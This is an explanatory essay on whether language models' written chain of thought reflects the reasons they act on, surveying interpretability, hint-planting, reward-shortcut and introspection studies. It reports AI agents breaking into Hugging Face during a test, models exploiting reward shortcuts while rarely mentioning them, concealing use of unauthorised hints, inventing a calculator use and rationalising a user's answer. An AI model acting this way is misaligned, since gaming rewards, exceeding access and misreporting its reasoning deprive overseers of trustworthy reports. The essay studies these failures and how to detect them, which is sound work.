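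Outside such experiments, investigators usually have to infer an agent's goal from records of past events. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined transcripts of the behaviour, reasoning and messages of OpenAI agents that had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. It concluded that the agents seemed to have been trying mainly to understand how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

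## Whether the reasons a language model states are the ones it acts on

METR could judge what the OpenAI agents were trying to achieve partly because the agents had written down much of their reasoning. Many language models now write out intermediate steps before they answer, and people read this text, the **chain of thought**, to find out why a model did something. They get the right explanation only if the model acted on the reasons it wrote down.

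A model writes its chain of thought in the same way as everything else:

1. It takes in all the text so far, including what it has already written.
2. Its layers turn this text into a probability for every possible next token.
3. The program that runs the model picks a token, usually with some randomness, and adds it to the text.
4. The process starts again with the longer text, until the model ends its steps and gives an answer.

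"Reasoning models" such as DeepSeek's R1 get extra training in writing out steps before they answer. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, explain that R1 was trained on problems whose answers a program could check. When an answer was right, training made the whole text that led to it more likely, whether or not the steps made sense. So this training favours steps that help the model reach right answers, with no direct pressure for those steps to describe what goes on inside it.

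A chain of thought can relate to the answer in at least three ways:

- It can **carry** the computation. Someone doing long division on paper reads back the digits she has written, and one wrong digit spoils the answer.
- It can **accompany** the computation, as when a cook recites a recipe while his hands do what they have always done.
- It can **rationalise** an answer that something else has already fixed. A manager who has promised a job to his nephew may still write a careful comparison of the candidates.

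### How a model added 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, for the sum of 36 and 59 in one word. It answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The calculation they had traced inside the model looked quite different from this explanation.

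The model added 36 and 59 using two paths at once. One estimated the size of the sum, adding something near 36 to something near 60 to get something near 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, which give a sum ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two paths together give 95. The estimate can be off by nearly 5 without changing the answer, and neither path carries a digit.

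A model's artificial neurons are hard to interpret because most of them take part in several unrelated jobs. *Circuit Tracing* addresses this with a **replacement model**, trained to imitate parts of the original using 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to something a person can name. To label the features involved in addition, the researchers ran all 10,000 sums from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99 and plotted where each feature was active. A feature for "the second number ends in 9" makes evenly spaced stripes on such a plot. The researchers then calculated how strongly the active features influenced one another and the answer, and removed the weak links.

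The resulting diagram is only a hypothesis about the original model, so the researchers tested their diagrams by altering features in the original and watching its output. Their best test of the addition features used a list of scientific references. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was also active when the model predicted the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the first volume was 1959, so volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding a 9 and a 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, which ends in 8 because 9 + 9 = 18.

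Lindsey and colleagues' method gave satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. Even for these, the diagrams capture a small fraction of what the model does, and they don't show how it selects which earlier tokens to use. The part the method misses could include a carrying mechanism, but the two paths already account for the answer, so there is little reason to think it does.

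The model's explanation was partly right, since the model did combine 6 and 9 to get the last digit. But the explanation included carrying, which the model hadn't done, and left out the estimate, which it had. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add through training that shaped whatever circuits gave right answers, and separately learned to explain addition by imitating explanations that people write. The explanation also came after the answer, like the shoppers' reports on why they had chosen their stockings, so it couldn't have been part of the calculation. If the model had worked out the sum in writing, the carried 1 might have been a real step.

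The same researchers traced some chains of thought. In one, the model needed the square root of 0.64 and really did work out the square root of 64. In another, it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly. It claimed to have used a calculator, but it didn't have one and apparently guessed.

In a third case, a user said he had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The model was going to multiply the cosine by 5, so it divided 4 by 5 and reported a cosine of 0.8. The true value, with the angle in radians, is about 0.755. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the chain of thought changed to reach the new answer. With the square root, the model got 8 whatever the user suggested.

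The model then used the invented 0.8 as the input to the next step. The written steps were therefore both a rationalisation and part of the computation, so showing that an answer depends on them doesn't show that they contain the model's real reasons.

### Planting a hint

A chain of thought is easier to test from outside, by adding something to the prompt that biases the model's answer and checking whether the model mentions it. In 2023 Miles Turpin and three colleagues gave models worked examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, but justified their choices by citing the content of the questions. Of 426 explanations for biased answers, only one mentioned the pattern.

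In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tried this on reasoning models, in "Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think". They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. In some versions, the user said that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. In others, the prompt contained an answer obtained through unauthorised access to a computer system. When the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and R1 39 per cent, averaged over six kinds of hint. For the unauthorised answers, the figures were 41 per cent for Claude and 19 per cent for R1.

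A model can also switch answers by chance, which Chen's group corrected for. Suppose a model switches to the hinted answer on 120 questions out of 1,000, but would have switched to that answer on 20 of them if asked again without the hint. Then in about a sixth of the switches, the hint had no influence for the model to mention.

Researchers trained models in settings where an unintended shortcut earned the full reward. The models learned to take the shortcut more than 99 per cent of the time, but in most of the settings they mentioned it in less than 2 per cent of their chains of thought.

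Later results differ a lot. *Lie to Me* (2026) mentions an earlier comparison in which reasoning models were much more faithful than ordinary ones, though it used only one kind of hint. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which misleading hints had influenced 12 openly available reasoning models:

| Where the model acknowledged the hint | Share of cases |
| --- | --- |
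| Only in the chain of thought | 55.4% |
| In both the chain of thought and the final answer | 32.3% |
| Only in the final answer | 0.5% |
| Nowhere | 11.8% |

(The 32.3 per cent is what remains after the other three.) In these chains of thought, the models acknowledged the hint in nearly 88 per cent of cases, far more often than Claude and R1 did in 2025. The studies used different models and may have counted different things as an acknowledgement, so the difference doesn't show that models have become more candid. The gap between acknowledgement rates in the chain of thought and in the answer is more informative, because both rates come from the same cases. Someone who reads only the final answers would miss most of the hint's influence.

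A model that leaves out the hint has not necessarily given a false reason, because an influence isn't always a reason. A professor's opinion could make the arguments for one answer more likely to come up, just as position may have changed which stockings seemed best to a shopper. If the model then chooses that answer because of those arguments, its account is incomplete, but the reasons in it are real. The invented cosine is a worse failure because there the model derived the supposed premise from the conclusion.

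### Inconsistency without hints

Planted hints are artificial, so Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning in ordinary questions. They wrote 4,834 pairs such as "Is the Ajay River south of Salar de Arizaro?" and "Is Salar de Arizaro south of the Ajay River?" The river is in India and the salt flat is in Argentina, so the answers are No and Yes. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered No to the first question in 198 of 200 attempts, citing the hemispheres. It also answered No to the second in 126 of 200. In the paper's example of this wrong answer, the stated reason is that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

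The researchers asked 15 models each question ten times. They counted a pair of questions as unfaithful if the model tended to favour Yes or No on that type of question and was right at least 50 percentage points less often on the version where the favoured answer was wrong.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
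| Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with up to 1,024 tokens of thinking | 0.04% |

The lowest figure represents only two pairs. Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that about 2 per cent of their material is still ambiguous, so a couple of badly worded questions could explain it. More thinking didn't always lower the rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rose slightly when it could write up to 64,000 tokens, because it often made up reasons for an answer where, with a lower limit, it had written that it didn't know.

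The model may recall different facts when a question is worded differently, in which case it would be reporting its reasons correctly but the reasons would be bad. Arcuschin and colleagues reply that the facts change selectively, with the right value in one version of the question and the wrong value in the other. This is weak evidence, because they had selected pairs in which the model did well on one version and badly on the other. They also have better evidence. In a typical model, 18 per cent of the unfaithful pairs used the same facts but a different argument, which differences in recall can't explain. They could also partly predict the bias from the model's internal state before it wrote any reasoning.

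*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) similarly found that four models gave more credit to sources that sounded methodical, but hardly distinguished valid statistics from impossible ones. Turning on the chain of thought neither caused this bias nor corrected it. In this case, the written reasoning seems mainly to accompany a judgement the model was already likely to make.

Arcuschin and colleagues also looked at difficult competition problems that models had answered correctly. One problem asks for which whole numbers *n* the equation

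2*a*ⁿ + 3*b*ⁿ = 4*c*ⁿ

has a solution in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found a solution for *n* = 1 and tried one set of numbers for *n* = 2, which failed. It then claimed that a "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every larger *n*. There was no such examination in the text. When the researchers showed the step to the same model in a new conversation, it judged the step invalid.

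### Problems that need written steps

A model may not need its chain of thought to compare two rivers or follow a hint, but harder problems can require it because a model has a fixed number of layers. A model with 80 layers can do only 80 layers' worth of sequential work before it produces the next token, however long the calculation is. If it writes down an intermediate result, it can start the next step from that result.

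In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google found that their largest model solved about 18 per cent of a set of school maths problems when it answered directly and 57 per cent when it wrote out steps first. Asking for the steps after the answer, or for a row of dots instead of steps, didn't help much. If the steps had only displayed knowledge the model was already using, it shouldn't have mattered whether they came before or after the answer.

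In 2024 Jacob Pfau and two colleagues trained small models to write dots before answering, which let them solve certain problems they couldn't solve by answering immediately. The models needed special training to do this, and the problems allowed many calculations to run in parallel. But the result means that an improvement from extra tokens doesn't prove that the words matter.

In 2025, Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied the point to hints by repeating earlier experiments with hints so complicated that a model had to work through them in several steps. The models wrote those steps down, where a reader could see them. Models could learn to disguise what they were doing when they had a lot of help, such as detailed instructions from people. The findings on simple hints are therefore a poor guide to long, difficult plans, which a model has to work out in writing.

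The most direct way to test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning is to change the reasoning. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes two earlier studies in which researchers cut chains of thought short or inserted errors into them, and the models' answers often stayed the same.

*Breaking the Chain* (2026) makes this test more exact by having the model write an intermediate structure from which a fixed rule gives the decision. Suppose a model marks essays by ticking boxes for argument, evidence and style, and an essay passes with at least two ticks. The first measure is how often the model's verdict matches its own ticks. The second is how often the verdict also matches the changed ticks after someone edits them. If 90 verdicts in 100 match at first but only 50 match both times, the scores are .90 and .50. In the 40 cases that matched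 only at first, the model probably judged the essay directly and filled in ticks that agreed with its judgement.

### Is the text thinking?

Kambhampati and colleagues want researchers to stop calling the text a model produces before its answer "thinking" or "reasoning". They don't dispute that this text improves answers, but they deny that it leads to the answer in a way a reader can follow and rely on.

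Their strongest evidence comes from small models trained to solve mazes. Each training example contained a maze, a record of how a standard search algorithm had explored it, and the correct path. A program could check every step the trained models wrote, and valid steps were only loosely correlated with correct paths. The researchers then trained other models on examples that paired each maze with the search record of a different maze. These models found correct paths as well as the first ones did, and sometimes better. Accuracy fell only when the training data mixed correct and swapped records. The models seem to have benefited from the records' consistent format, even when the contents were irrelevant to the maze.

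The length of a chain of thought can also mislead. Models trained on complicated mazes sometimes wrote extremely long search records for a field with no walls, where the algorithm would need very little work. In another experiment, people were more likely to accept an answer they couldn't check if they saw a chain of thought with it, even when the answer was wrong.

The maze results show that useful steps needn't be meaningful, but not that the steps of large models are usually meaningless. Those models learned from human writing, in which the steps of an argument normally bear on its conclusion. Replacing the steps in a chain of thought about the square root of 0.64 with steps about something else would probably make the answer worse.

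Kambhampati and colleagues also dismiss the "aha" that R1 sometimes writes in the middle of a problem, arguing that a model has no internal state for the word to express and that only one token has changed afterwards. But something in the model made "aha" likely at that point, and the studies of Claude's workspace and of the addition features found internal states that affect what a model writes. The "aha" could still be an empty imitation of human writing. Researchers would have to check whether the model had just reached a new intermediate result.

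*Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues, by contrast, that imitating step-by-step reasoning is a kind of reasoning, because it can produce new information, and that some fast human thinking works similarly. This is plausible when the model uses the written steps to compute its answer. A model that writes 21, doubles it to 42 and adds 7 has used one result to get the next, even if it learned to do so by imitation. The argument is much less plausible for the swapped mazes, where the text helps the model without containing any premises about the maze it is solving.

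### Can a model report its own states?

The model that added 36 and 59 misdescribed its method, but it might still report other internal states correctly. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this by planting a state in a model and asking the model about it. For example, to find the pattern for "bread", he recorded the model's internal activity when someone asked it about bread and subtracted the average for other words. He then added this pattern to the model's activity, told the model that researchers might be injecting thoughts, and asked whether it detected one.

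A trial counted as a success only if the model said yes before naming the right concept. The order matters because a model can read its own output. In one trial, Claude Opus 4.1 denied noticing anything, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of its denial, and then changed its mind. A person could have spotted the out-of-place word by reading the text.

With the best settings, Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials. The normal public versions of Claude raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. If the true rate were above 3 per cent, the chance of seeing none in 100 trials would be less than 5 per cent. But versions trained to avoid refusals sometimes raised many false alarms. Models that had not yet been trained as assistants did no better than chance. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment,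 just 2 of 50 replies hinted at the injected concept.

To check whether the injection simply makes a model more likely to say yes, Lindsey tried the same injections with unrelated questions whose answer was no, and found no increase in yes answers. *Latent Introspection* (2026) also found almost no change on questions with an obvious answer, while the probability of a yes to questions about injected thoughts rose by as much as 39.1 percentage points. But the shift was sometimes even larger on confusing questions, so some of the apparent introspection could be a general disturbance that appears whenever the model has no clear answer.

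The model may also detect that something is wrong but only guess at what it is. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues) confirmed that models can detect injections without false alarms. But *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found that large open models often detected an injection and then named the wrong concept, typically something common and concrete such as an apple. One of Lindsey's models that was prone to false alarms also favoured "apple".

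In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, "bread", into Opus 4.1's reply and then asked the model whether it had meant to say that. The model normally answered that the word was an accident. If he first injected the pattern for "bread" into its activity from before the reply, it answered that the word was intended. So the answer seems to have depended on the model's earlier internal state, and not just on whether the word fitted. An honest report should depend on a real state in this way, but the model was still wrong about where the word came from. People who defended a photograph they hadn't chosen made a similar mistake without anyone having planted a preference in their brains.

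### What would show that a stated reason was a motivating one

Suppose an AI agent books a room at the Grand for a traveller and writes that it chose the Grand because it is the closest hotel to the station. The Grand is also the first hotel on the list. The booking fits the stated reason perfectly, but it would fit just as well if the agent always took the first hotel. An investigator can separate the two by running the task again with changes:

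| Change | If closeness was the reason | If the agent takes the first hotel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Move the Grand to the bottom of the list | Books the Grand | Books the new first hotel |
| Make the Crown, lower on the list, the closest | Books the Crown | Books the Grand |
| Say that the traveller is coming by car | May well book another hotel | Books the Grand |

The last change matters because closeness could cause the choice without being the agent's reason for it, just as the climber's thought loosened his grip. For example, the agent might pick whichever hotel has the smallest number after its name. It would pass the first two tests but still book the closest hotel for a traveller who is driving. If closeness to the station was its reason, the agent should give it less weight when the traveller no longer needs the station.

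*Would this change your answer?* (2026) uses experiments of this kind on chains of thought that no one designed to be misleading. The experiments turned up false reasons, as well as chains of thought that left out important parts of a decision. In one example, a model's stated reason for choosing the cartoon *Phineas and Ferb* was that the programme had been a big hit. Tools for examining the internals of a small reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, added nothing to what researchers could learn from the transcript alone.

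Changing the task can't always show which reasons an agent acted on. If the Grand's closeness and its place on the list were each enough for the agent to book it, changing either one makes no difference, although both may have contributed. An investigator would then need to find the agent's internal representation of closeness and alter it during the decision. If closeness motivated the booking and the agent reports it for that reason, both the booking and the stated reason should change. If only the stated reason changes, the representation affects the explanation but not the choice. Roughly this happened when researchers altered Claude's count of the characters in a line. Its report changed, but it broke the line in the same place.

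Showing that a stated reason is wrong is much easier than showing that it is right. Suppose an agent says it booked the Grand for a traveller who needs the station because the hotel is close to it. If the agent still books the Grand when every other hotel is closer, closeness can't explain its choices. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore recommend using chains of thought more to discount unreliable answers than to certify good ones.

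METR's conclusion about the agents that broke into Hugging Face could in principle be tested in the same way. If the agents attacked mainly to understand the scoring, explaining it to them in advance should reduce the attacks much more than if they attacked to get the answers.
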